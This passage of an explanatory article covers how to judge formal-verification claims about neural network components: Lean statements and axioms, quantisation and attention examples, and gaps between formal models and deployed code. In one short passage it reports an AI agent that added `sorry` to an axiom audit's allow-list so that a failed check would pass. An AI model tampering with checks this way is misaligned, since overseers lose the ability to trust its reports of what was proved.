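# From Proof to Running Code: Judging Verification Claims about Neural Network Components

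## Proofs, models and running code: the basic terms

Formal verification uses mathematical proofs that a computer can check to establish that a system has a stated property. For neural networks, the proof usually covers one component. It might bound the error from storing numbers with fewer digits, or how much a layer's output can change when its input changes slightly. Such a proof applies to a mathematical description of the component, which differs from the program that serves the network to users. That program uses rounded arithmetic, its own number formats and routines that engineers have tuned for a particular chip. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), who present *TORCHLEAN*, a framework for writing and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, warn that people can end up proving a property of one object while the deployed system executes another.

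### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The most common kind of layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b (the bias), and applies a simple function (the activation) to each entry of the result. The usual activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), b is (−4, 0), and the input is (1, 1). Multiplying by W gives (3, 3), adding b gives (−1, 3), and applying ReLU gives (0, 3).

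Language models also contain attention, which lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on other tokens. Three matrix multiplications turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the program takes the dot product of its query with every token's key and divides by √d, where d is the length of a key. The results are the attention scores. A function called softmax converts them into attention weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. George and colleagues write the whole operation as

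softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. The mask M adds a hugely negative number to the score of any token that the current one may not use.

If d = 4, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the two keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0), then the dot products are 4 and 2, the scores are 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.731 and 0.269. If the values are the single numbers 10 and 20, the output is 12.69. If an error lowers the first score from 2 to 1, both weights become 0.5. A common measure of such a change is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Here it is 0.231. Total variation can never exceed 1, so a theorem that bounds it by 1 is true of any two sets of weights and gives no information about how much they differ. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous.

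### How programs store the numbers

Quantisation saves memory by storing each number as a small integer that counts steps of a fixed size s, called the quantisation step or scale. In ONNX, a common file format for networks, this operation is called *QuantizeLinear*. The program divides the number by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer and adds an offset called the zero point. If the result falls outside the range of the storage format, the program stores the nearest end of the range instead. Signed 8-bit integers range from −128 to 127. In one example from the ONNX documentation, the scale is 2, the zero point is 128 and the format holds 0 to 255. The value 3 becomes 1.5, rounds to 2 and is stored as 130, while 1000 is stored as 255. To read a number back, the program uses *DequantizeLinear*, which subtracts the zero point and multiplies by the scale. The stored 130 comes back as 4,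 which differs from the original 3 by 1, or half a step.

Floating-point formats store a fixed number p of significant binary digits and an exponent, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow. In the common 32-bit format, float32, p is 24, and the values just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 should give 16,777,217, which float32 cannot represent. That number lies halfway between two neighbours, and the default rule rounds it to the one whose last of the 24 digits is zero, which is 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 16,777,216 unchanged, but adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218, so the order of the additions can change the result.

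Floating-point rounding is usually modelled by treating each operation as the exact one followed by a small relative error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a bound of u = 2⁻ᵖ on this error under round-to-nearest, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. The model applies only when results do not overflow the format, and for results very close to zero it uses a tiny absolute error instead of the relative one.

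### How far an output can move

A Lipschitz constant of a function f is a number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, so two papers can print different constants for the same function without either being wrong. Softmax is a case in point. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that its smallest constant is ½, where earlier work had given 1. For ReLU the smallest constant is 1.

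*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) derives the smallest constant for the matrix part of a layer in a few lines. Subtracting the outputs for u and v cancels the bias and leaves W(u − v), so the smallest constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is called the spectral norm of W. The example matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is the same length. Every other vector is a combination of these two perpendicular directions, so no vector stretches by more than 3, and the spectral norm is 3 even though no entry of the matrix exceeds 2.

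The full layer, including bias and ReLU, obeys the same bound. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Their outputs, (0, 3) and (2, 6), are about 3.61 apart, which is within the bound of 3√2 ≈ 4.24. When layers are applied in sequence, their constants multiply, so a layer with constant 3 followed by one with constant 2 has a constant of at most 6. This product is often far larger than necessary, because the direction that the first layer stretches most need not be the one that the second stretches most.

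Some functions, such as attention and rounding, have no Lipschitz constant. Softmax has a constant of ½, but attention as a whole has none because queries and keys both grow with the input, so the scores grow with its square. The bounds that Luo and colleagues collect either hold only for inputs within some limit or depend on the input's size. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 2 sends 0.99 to 0 and 1.01 to 2, so a difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 2, and closer pairs on either side of 1 make the ratio arbitrarily large. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately.

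### Proof assistants and network verifiers

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Lean and Rocq are widely used examples. Most users enter tactics, which are commands that carry out a step of the proof, instead of writing out the whole proof by hand. Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* notes that some tactics run complex decision procedures. The tactics build a complete proof as a data object, which a small separate program called the proof checker then accepts or rejects.

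This division limits what users have to trust. In Rocq, the theorem serves as a type, as "integer" does in ordinary programming, and the proof checker tests whether the proof object has that type. The Rocq Prover manual explains that users can therefore rely on complex tactics written by outsiders without worrying about bugs in them, because the proof checker examines whatever the tactics produce. Lean has the same design, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that users can extract a finished proof and verify it without trusting the larger system. The proof checker is still a trusted part, meaning software whose correctness people take for granted, but it is small.

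When a proof checker accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. The formal statement is the exact proposition, with all its assumptions. An axiom is a proposition that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and any axiom the author adds must also be sound for the theorem to hold. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, a proof checker cannot determine whether the proposition is the one its author intended.

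A network verifier automatically tries to bound a trained network's outputs over an entire region of inputs. The user supplies the network, the region and a property to check. The simplest method passes intervals through the layers. Suppose each entry of the input to the example layer lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A few arithmetic operations then bound the outputs for all of these infinitely many inputs. The first row of W gives a value between 2.7 and 3.3, and adding the bias of −4 makes it negative, so ReLU returns 0. The second output stays between 2.7 and 3.3.

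The method works because whenever the inputs to an operation lie in their intervals, its output lies in the interval that the verifier computed. This guarantee holds from layer to layer, but the intervals tend to widen along the way. George and colleagues tried 30 verification problems on networks that classify handwritten digits. They settled none with plain intervals and six with linear bounds, which track how quantities vary together.

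A proof assistant can handle a theorem about every matrix and every step size, but someone has to find the proof. A verifier works automatically. Its answer covers only one network and one region, and the program itself may contain mistakes. The two kinds of tool can be combined, as when George and colleagues use outside solvers to search for bounds and Lean to check the result. Such a computed result is called a certificate, and it guarantees a property of a particular network or input if the theory behind it applies.

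A method is sound if it never guarantees a property that is false. Soundness is relative to what is being certified. Murray found that a certifier that is sound for networks in real arithmetic can issue false certificates for the same networks in float32. Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a certifier that never issues a certificate is sound.

### One theorem, four objects

A paper on quantisation might include the sentence "Rounding a number to a grid of step s moves it by at most s/2." This leaves open, among other things, what kind of number it covers, how ties are rounded and whether the grid is finite.

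The formal statement has to settle them. In Lean it could read:

```lean
theorem grid_error (x s : ℝ) (hs : 0 < s) :
    |x - s * round (x / s)| ≤ s / 2
```

Here x and s are real numbers, `hs` is the assumption that s is positive, and the last line is the conclusion. Without `hs` the proposition would be false, since a negative s makes the right-hand side negative and an absolute value is never negative. The proof is short because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contains the case s = 1, which is |x − round x| ≤ 1/2. Mathlib proves that round x equals the largest integer not above x + ½. It is therefore at most x + ½ and greater than x − ½, so it lies within ½ of x. Replacing x with x/s and multiplying through by s gives the general case.

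The formal model is the mathematical object that the formal statement is about, in this case the function that sends x to s · round(x/s). It works on real numbers, so its division is exact and its integers have no size limit. It always rounds halves up.

The deployed code is the program that actually runs, together with its libraries, number formats and hardware. It uses two separate routines. One divides by a scale, rounds, clips the result to the range and stores an integer. The other, perhaps much later, reads that integer and multiplies it by a scale. ONNX rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so the code and the formal model sometimes give different results. With x = 5 and s = 2, the quotient is 2.5. Mathlib's function rounds it to 3, which reads back as 6, and the ONNX rule rounds it to 2, which reads back as 4. Both results differ from 5 by exactly 1, which equals s/2, so the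 bound of s/2 still holds. An implementation gap is a difference between the formal model and the deployed code that could make the proved property fail. The rounding difference alone is not an implementation gap, because it cannot break the bound.

For the theorem to apply, the code has to do three things:

- **Round to the nearest integer.** Halves may go either way. Documentation does not always settle how a routine rounds: UXL Foundation's *DynamicDequantize*, a specification for reading quantised numbers back, leaves the rounding mode to each library.
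- **Stay in range.** The rounded quotient, plus any zero point, has to fit the storage format.
- **Use the same s when reading back.** The ONNX reading routine receives its scale as a separate input, so the surrounding program has to supply the right one.

The theorem also assumes exact division and multiplication. Code that does them in floating point needs a small extra allowance for rounding.

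The proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person has to compare that statement with the sentence in the paper, and the match between the formal model and the deployed code needs separate evidence. Published projects differ in how much of this chain they prove. Murray proved the theory of a robustness certifier in Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate, unproved Python program. In TorchLean, the framework of George and colleagues, a Lean program can call GPU kernels, which are routines that run on a graphics processor. The proof checker covers neither these kernels nor Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. Where the developers have only tested that a GPU kernel agrees with its formal definition, they record the agreement as an assumption.

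## Finding out what the formal statement says

A reviewer can compare a formal statement with the sentence it supports using only the paper and a copy of the Lean project, without knowing anything about the deployed code. This comparison is worth doing first, because even a perfect match between theorem and program doesn't support the sentence if the theorem is about something else.

### Building the project and printing the statement

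Lean and Mathlib change often, and a definition can shift in meaning between versions, so a project should specify the exact version of each. The project behind *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) does this, and two commands rebuild it. `lake exe cache get` downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib, and `lake build` checks the project's own proofs. Old versions of Lean also have bugs that later versions fixed. Before version 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could report success for a theorem that had never passed the proof checker. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace at least three proofs claimed by the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

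After the build, the reviewer asks Lean for the statement and for everything the proof takes on trust. For the rounding theorem `grid_error` above, the commands are:

```lean
#check @grid_error
-- ∀ (x s : ℝ), 0 < s → |x - s * ↑(round (x / s))| ≤ s / 2

#print axioms grid_error
```

Lean added the arrow ↑, which was not in the source, to mark the conversion of an integer into a real number. Lean fills in many such details, and the option `pp.all` displays all of them. Its choices can be surprising. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a session in which an AI model wrote `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)`. The result was 1, although the expression looks like the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. Lean treated 1 and 7 as natural numbers, whose division drops the remainder, so the exponent was 0.

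The reviewer then writes down each variable with its type, each assumption, the conclusion, and the order of "for all" and "there exists", and notes the counterpart of each item in the paper. A familiar name may not have its usual meaning, so the reviewer also prints every definition that the project introduces and the definitions that those use.

Reviewers don't need to read the lemmas inside a finished proof this way. As Mickus and Petkevičius point out, an odd or trivial lemma cannot make a faithful theorem false once the proof checker has accepted the whole proof. This keeps the check manageable for very large proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has about 17.4 million lines. Reviewers compared its final statement and definitions with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and ran independent proof checkers over the rest.

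### Axioms and unfinished steps

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof uses, including those it reaches through other lemmas. For most theorems built on Mathlib, the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

- **`propext`** makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- **`Quot.sound`** makes related objects equal when a construction merges them into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
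- **`Classical.choice`** lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty. Lean uses it to derive the rule that every proposition is either true or false.

Mathlib itself relies on all three, so their presence is no cause for concern.

The name `sorryAx` means that the proof is unfinished. Authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. Other theorems can then use the unfinished lemma without containing the word `sorry` themselves, so searching the text of one theorem can miss the gap. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from APAP, a project on sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced members. The Lean version of the paper's Lemma 7 states the result correctly, but its proof depends on a `sorry` somewhere in the lemmas it uses.

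Two other kinds of entry need closer inspection. The first is `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which comes from the tactic `native_decide`. This tactic checks a statement by compiling it to machine code and running the result, so the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as the proof checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in the generated code, and a feature that substitutes a faster routine for a definition, have led to proofs of false statements. Doing the computation inside the proof checker avoids this risk but can take a lot of time or memory. Mickus and Petkevičius describe a check of a 17,926-step schedule that passed in two and a half minutes without `native_decide`, then ran out of memory while saving its result.

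The second is any axiom the project adds. An author who writes `axiom h : P` can prove P by citing `h`, whether or not P is true. Sometimes such an axiom legitimately records a fact outside Lean, such as the agreement between a GPU kernel and its formal definition. The claim must then state that fact as a condition.

Projects can automate this check. *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* describes an audit that runs with every build, covers 6,709 declarations (named definitions and theorems), and fails if any of them uses an axiom outside the standard three. But an audit is also code that someone can edit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an AI agent repairing a failed build added `sorry` to the audit's list of expected axioms so that the check would pass. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later.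 Reviewers can avoid depending on the project's script by running `#print axioms` themselves.

Even an audit that nobody has tampered with can miss a serious problem, because it lists axioms but not the assumptions written into the theorem. Suppose someone added to `grid_error` the assumption that x/s lies within ½ of its rounded value. The proof would take one line of algebra and the axiom list would be clean, even though the assumption already contained the whole result.

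Authors can also put an assumption inside a structure, which bundles data and properties. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists twenty of its own entries that fall short of their textbook claims. In eleven of them, the structure includes the textbook conclusion as one of its properties, and the theorem only restates it. A statement can also list an assumption that its proof never uses. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, includes a script that reports which assumptions each proof needs.

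### True theorems that support less than the sentence

Suppose a paper claims that rounding to a grid of step s causes an error of at most a fixed multiple of s. Lean can prove all three statements below, but only `uniform` supports the paper's claim.

```lean
theorem uniform :
    ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x s : ℝ, 0 < s →
      |x - s * round (x / s)| ≤ C * s

theorem pointwise :
    ∀ x s : ℝ, 0 < s →
      ∃ C : ℝ, |x - s * round (x / s)| ≤ C * s

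theorem impossible (x s : ℝ)
    (h : ∀ y : ℝ, |y| ≤ 127 * s) :
    |x - s * round (x / s)| ≤ 0
```

**The constant may depend on the wrong variable.** In `uniform`, a single C must work for every x and s, and C = ½ does. In `pointwise`, C comes after x and s, so it can be different each time, and the proof can set it to the error divided by s. The same proof works if any other function replaces `round`, so the theorem establishes nothing about rounding. The APAP project contains a real example. Theorem 1 of the paper requires an absolute constant c, but its Lean counterpart introduces c after the set A and the number N, so c may differ from one set to the next.

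**Assumptions that nothing satisfies.** The condition in `impossible` may have been meant to keep x within the range of an 8-bit integer, but it covers every real number y. No step size s meets it, because y = 127s + 1 is too large when s is positive, and y = 1 is too large when s is zero or negative. Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, including that rounding causes no error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for AI provers. One problem assumed that a certain property failed, although Lean could prove that it held. The best safeguard is a concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions, ideally with realistic numbers.

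**Added assumptions.** *Fyan* (2026) discusses an exercise about every normal operator (a type of linear map) on a complex inner-product space, but the Lean version covers only finite-dimensional spaces. Mickus and Petkevičius construct a simpler case from the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative a and b. A version that assumes a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 is just as provable, but it excludes every pair in which either number is less than 1. For neural networks, an extra assumption is often a limit on the size of the input. The limit may be unavoidable, since attention has no Lipschitz constant without one. In that case, the fault lies in any description of the theorem that omits the limit.

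**Special cases.** *A Quantum Roadmap for Softmax Attention* (Reinhardt and Hauser, 2026) reports that Lean has checked the "algebraic core" of a quantum version of attention. The construction has a single attention head, its inputs and outputs are probability distributions, and its scores are normalised. An ordinary language model meets none of these conditions. Reinhardt and Hauser state the restrictions plainly, but anyone who cites the work as a verification of softmax attention leaves them out.

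**Default values.** Every Lean function returns a value for every input of the right type, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Division by zero gives 0, as does the square root of a negative number, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. Lean can therefore prove |x/s − round(x/s)| ≤ ½ with no condition on the scale s, because both terms are 0 when s is 0. This matters in practice because many programs set s from the largest value in a block. If every value is zero, so is s, and the floating-point division 0/0 produces "not a number".

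Attention has a similar edge case. If a mask excludes every token, a formal model that gives excluded tokens a weight of exactly zero divides 0 by 0. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so every weight is 0 and the weights don't sum to one. A correct theorem that they sum to one must assume that at least one token remains.

Such faults are common even in published collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,318 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks for AI provers. The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 divisions with no evident guard against zero and 796 subtractions of natural numbers in which a negative result might be replaced by zero. Many findings are only warnings, but for 398 the tools supplied machine-checkable evidence that the statement was unprovable or empty of content. The totals count some faults several times because many versions contain the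 same problems.

### How reliably people and models judge the match

Venturim and colleagues built LeanTrail to find out which results of a paper a Lean project has really proved. For each definition, lemma or theorem in the paper, a search program picks 20 candidate declarations from the project. A language model then judges whether any of them states the same result, part of it, or neither. The model receives only the statements. A separate program follows the dependencies to look for `sorry`, so an error by the model cannot cause an unfinished proof to be counted as finished. If the project has a blueprint, a written plan that links results to Lean code, LeanTrail looks at that too.

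Two annotators who knew Lean reviewed 98 items from three projects and agreed on a label for each. Only seven were fully formalised. Another five had a correct statement with an incomplete proof, 23 had a partial match, 13 existed only in the plan, and 50 were missing. Venturim and colleagues ran two judge models three times each, with these results:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
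| Correct label | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Reported more than the project had | 4.4% | 0% |
| Reported less than the project had | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| Fully formalised items recognised | 85.7% | 52.4% |

Both models' overall accuracy is misleadingly high because neither erred on the 63 items that were missing or existed only in the plan. On the 35 items with at least a partial match, Gemini was right 77% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 79%, according to the published counts. When Gemini reported an item as fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time, always on one of two statements from the same project. GPT-6 Sol made no such error but often rejected faithful statements over harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold. Those rejections waste a reviewer's time, whereas Gemini's errors can let a false claim through.

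These figures rest on few examples, and the annotators worked together, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately. Disagreement is likely in borderline cases. *Fyan* reports on 51 statements that differed from the source text in one direction, or matched it only after some argument. Experts accepted 18 as consistent with the text and rejected 33. LeanTrail's proof check also looks only for `sorry`, so a proof that rests on an axiom added by the project would pass as complete, though none of the three projects had such an axiom.

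Mickus and Petkevičius separate the state of the proof from the match with the source by giving each claim two scores. The technical level describes the proof:

- **Level 0:** there is only ordinary text.
- **Level 1:** the statement compiles, but its proof is missing or rests on an added axiom.
- **Level 2:** the theorem's own proof is complete, but it uses unfinished lemmas or `native_decide`.
- **Level 3:** the whole proof is complete and uses only the standard axioms.
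- **Level 4:** the theorem also meets Mathlib's standards, including review by its maintainers.

The credited level cannot exceed the technical level, and it drops if the statement does not match the source. A special case with fixed constants has a credited level of at most 2, and a weaker statement has a credited level of 0. Once proved, the inequality restricted to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 would therefore have a technical level of 3 but a credited level of 0.

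The scores were applied to ten "missions" on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI systems formalise mathematics together. All ten concern algorithms that multiply large integers in fewer than about n log n steps.

| Missions | Platform status | Technical level | Credited level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proved | 3 | 3 | The theorem covers the full claim |
| 2 | Proved | 3 | 2 | The theorem covers only fixed numerical tables |
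| 2 | Open | 2 | 2 | The statement is faithful, but one step is unfinished |
| 3 | Open | 1 or 2 | 0 | The source relies on five unproved assumptions that the target omits |

Five missions were labeled "Proved", and three of them had proved what the source claimed. The zeros in the last row mean that the target states more than the source can support, not that the proof is faulty.

Counting theorems would have made the results look much better, since 87.9% of the 289 distinct entries were marked as proved. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems for one of the open missions. Lean accepted all of them, but none brought the target closer to a proof, and two described the wrong arrangement of the data. The audit is itself limited because one person judged all the statements, the proofs were checked only on the platform's servers, and all ten missions belong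 to a single campaign.

### Keeping a review valid when the project changes

A reviewer approves a statement together with the definitions it uses, and either can change later. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles the clipping step in quantisation. The function `clamp lo hi x` moves x into the range from `lo` to `hi`, using the formula max(lo, min(hi, x)). If someone rewrites it as min(hi, max(lo, x)), the two versions agree when `lo` is at most `hi` and differ otherwise. With `lo` = 5, `hi` = 0 and x = 7, the result changes from 5 to 0. All the proofs still compile, and the text of every theorem stays the same.

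ProofPatch stores each review decision with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the expanded statement and every project definition it depends on. If the fingerprint changes, ProofPatch returns the decision to the reviewer unless Lean confirms, by unfolding definitions, that the old and new versions are equal. In the `clamp` example, six of seven decisions go back to the reviewer, and three of those six concern theorems that don't mention `clamp` by name.

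Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files. No real reviews existed, so they attached an artificial review decision to each of the 12,898 theorems. ProofPatch sent 118 theorems back for review. A comparison of the theorems' text sent back 94, 54 of them unnecessarily, and missed 78 of the 118. Reviewing every theorem in a changed file would have missed none but sent back all 12,898. ProofPatch could not miss any, because the test used the tool's own definition of a meaningful change.

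The tool can also look for faults in a statement. It searches for counterexamples, tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, and removes each assumption in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. Che and colleagues tried this on 1,527 statements that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly. Also flagging statements with removable assumptions raised the total to 85, with 75 correct. But the tests found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those they missed were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original sentence, which nobody can detect without reading that sentence.

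ProofPatch can also lock a statement so that no edit may change it. In 344 runs, an AI agent submitted 13 files that altered a locked statement or contained `sorry`, and none got through. With so few of these files, this was only a modest test of the lock.

### Two papers that show where the checking stops

Authors can spare reviewers much of this work by listing what Lean has checked. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) studies a form of attention that computes an extra matrix from the input and uses it to compare queries with keys. On some trained models this matrix hardly changes from one input to the next, so a program could store it once and reuse it. For each Lean file, an appendix lists which results Lean has checked and which rest on ordinary written proofs.

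For softmax, the checked column includes the facts that the weights are positive, sum to one, and stay the same if every score rises by the same amount. The Lipschitz bound for softmax is in the other column, so Lean has not checked it. Gokden uses the constant 1, which is valid but twice the smallest possible value. The bound on how far the attention weights move when a stored matrix replaces a fresh one depends on this constant, and Lean has not checked that bound either. Calling the paper "formally verified" would therefore suggest support for the stored matrix that the Lean files do not provide. According to the appendix, the full model is not formalised either, nor is the behaviour of masks that use a large finite number in place of minus infinity.

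Gokden also checked whether a definition could be satisfied trivially. A decoder is prefix-consistent if adding later tokens leaves its earlier outputs unchanged. Gokden proved in Lean that a decoder that never outputs anything meets this definition. The final definition also requires the decoder to return one row of output for each token.

*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) examines methods that quantise a network layer by layer and let later layers correct for earlier errors. Its Lean project has 969 theorems and uses only the three standard axioms. It also contains ten deliberately false statements that must fail and controls that must pass. If Lean accepted one of the false statements, the set-up would have a fault, such as a contradictory axiom or a script that ignores errors. These tests check the checking process and cannot show whether the other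 theorems match the paper.

Guo lists in detail what is not formalised. The main positive theorem shows that such corrections do not increase the mean-square error of the output in linear networks, under certain conditions on the rounding errors. The Lean version covers only errors that take finitely many values. The paper's leading example, dithered rounding, adds a random offset before rounding and subtracts it afterwards. Its errors can take any value in an interval, so the theorem still relies on the written proof in this case. Guo adds that no independent proof checker has been run on the project.

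## Connecting the formal model to the program that runs

A formal statement can match the sentence in the paper and still describe a different network from the one deployed. The second check is to find out what connects the formal model to the deployed code.

Engineers usually take a trained network out of its training framework, most often PyTorch, in two ways. For verification, they export it to an ONNX file, which a verifier reads. For everyday use, they load the trained weights into a serving engine, which has its own attention routines, memory layout and number formats. The verifier does not check the serving engine, and the engine may never read the ONNX file, so the two versions may have only the trained weights in common.

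### Where the meaning can change

Some exporters run the network once on an example input and record the operations it performs. George and colleagues point out that the recording can miss parts of the program that the run did not use. Suppose the program applies a mask only when a batch of texts contains padding, the filler tokens that make shorter texts as long as the longest. If the example has no padding, the exported network has no mask, so padding tokens will influence its output.

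An exporter can also record every operation and still change what one of them does. The meaning of an ONNX operator depends on the operator set version that the file declares. Since version 13, softmax has by default normalised along the last axis, so the weights in each row of attention scores sum to one. Earlier versions by default normalised all the scores of a batch item together. If an item has two rows of scores, both (2, 1), the newer default gives each row weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The older default gives each row 0.366 and 0.134, which sum to 0.5.

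Mistakes about the order of axes are easy to miss when the shapes fit anyway. Suppose a layer's outputs for two inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the program should add the bias (10, 20) to each. The correct results are (11, 22) and (13, 24). If the program instead adds 10 to both numbers in the first output and 20 to both in the second, the results are (11, 12) and (23, 24). With three inputs, the shapes would not match and the program would probably stop with an error.

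Padding can also mean the zeros that image networks add around the border of an image. Libraries differ in whether they count these zeros in an average. If a window contains 4, 8 and one added zero, the average is 4 when the zero counts and 6 when it does not. PyTorch counts it by default and ONNX does not, so the exporter has to set the option explicitly.

Number formats can change the result too. Many programs exclude a token by adding −10⁹ to its attention score. In the 16-bit format float16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, −10⁹ becomes minus infinity. As a result, when a mask excludes every token, a float16 program returns "not a number", while a float32 program returns equal weights.

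Some layers behave differently during training. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. In training mode it computes both from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses stored averages. In a batch with the values 2 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so 6 becomes 1 in training mode. With a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3, 6 becomes 2 in evaluation mode. In training mode the output for one input also depends on the rest of the batch, so a theorem about a function of that input alone does not apply.

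The serving engine can also introduce errors. It caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and an outdated entry or a wrong token position changes the output. George and colleagues include both faults in a collection of small test cases. They note that such errors often produce plausible results, so a verifier can issue a valid certificate for the wrong network.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often a conversion changes a verification result. The researchers converted networks from a verification competition from ONNX to C. ONNX does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, so the order had to be chosen during the conversion. Verifiers in the competition had found inputs that violated 208 of the properties. For two of these properties, none of those inputs caused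 a violation in the C program. The researchers took the verifiers' "safe" verdicts on trust, because a few runs cannot confirm a claim about infinitely many inputs.

### A wrong mask that leaves the theorem true

The attention example from the first section had two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 and values of 10 and 20. Suppose the program is updating the second token, and a third token follows with a score of 3 and a value of 50. A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens, so the correct mask excludes the third token.

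| Mask | Attention weights | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: excludes token 3 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 1 | 12.69 |
| Missing: excludes nothing | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 1 | 37.51 |
| Inverted: excludes tokens 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 50 |

A mask can be missing because the export did not record it. It can be inverted because PyTorch's own conventions conflict. In a mask, `True` means "use this token" for the function `scaled_dot_product_attention` but "ignore this token" for the `MultiheadAttention` layer.

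In all three rows, the theorem that attention weights sum to one holds, and a test that only adds up the weights passes. A useful formal statement has to cover the mask's effect. It could require that every excluded token has a weight of zero, or that changes to later tokens do not change earlier outputs. The second requirement is also easy to test. If the third token's value rises from 50 to 60, the correct output stays at 12.69, but the output without the mask rises to 44.16.

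### What each kind of link leaves trusted

People connect formal models to code in several ways, which differ mainly in how much users still have to trust.

| Link | What it establishes | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model written by hand beside the code | The model has the property | That the code behaves like the model |
| Code generated from the model | The generated program has the same meaning as the model, up to some stage of the translation | The remaining translation steps, the compiler and the hardware, plus rounding if the model uses real numbers |
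| Source code translated into the proof assistant | The translated code meets its specification | The translator, the compiler, the hardware and any models of special instructions |
| Small checker for results from outside tools | The result holds for the checker's copy of the network | The checker (unless someone has proved it sound), its arithmetic, and the match between its copy and the deployed network |
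| Software verifier run on C code | The C program has the property | The verifier, its model of the mathematical library, the compiler and the hardware |

A hand-written formal model is the easiest kind to produce, but it has the weakest link to the program that runs. LeanCert, a Lean library for computing guaranteed intervals, has a module that defines attention on lists of numbers. Anyone who applies it to a deployed model has to show separately that this definition matches that model. The module also shows why the first check comes first. According to its comments, the true output lies within the computed intervals, but the formal statements only compare the lengths of lists.

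Generating the code removes much of this gap. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) defines networks in Lean and generates the programs that train them. The generator writes a whole training step, from the network's output to the updated weights, as one graph in StableHLO, a format that machine-learning compilers read. Lean proofs establish that the gradients are the correct derivatives in exact real arithmetic, and that each weight update in the graph means the same as the proved update. Training then uses the same file that the proofs describe.

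Three things remain trusted: the rounding from real numbers to float32, the code that prints each operation as text, and the compiler with its runtime library. Koonce tests these by compiling the generated programs with a second compiler and comparing the results with separate versions of the networks written in JAX, another framework. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the seven main networks came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of their JAX versions. The proofs concern gradients, so they do not establish that a trained network is accurate or robust.

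### Production code translated into Lean

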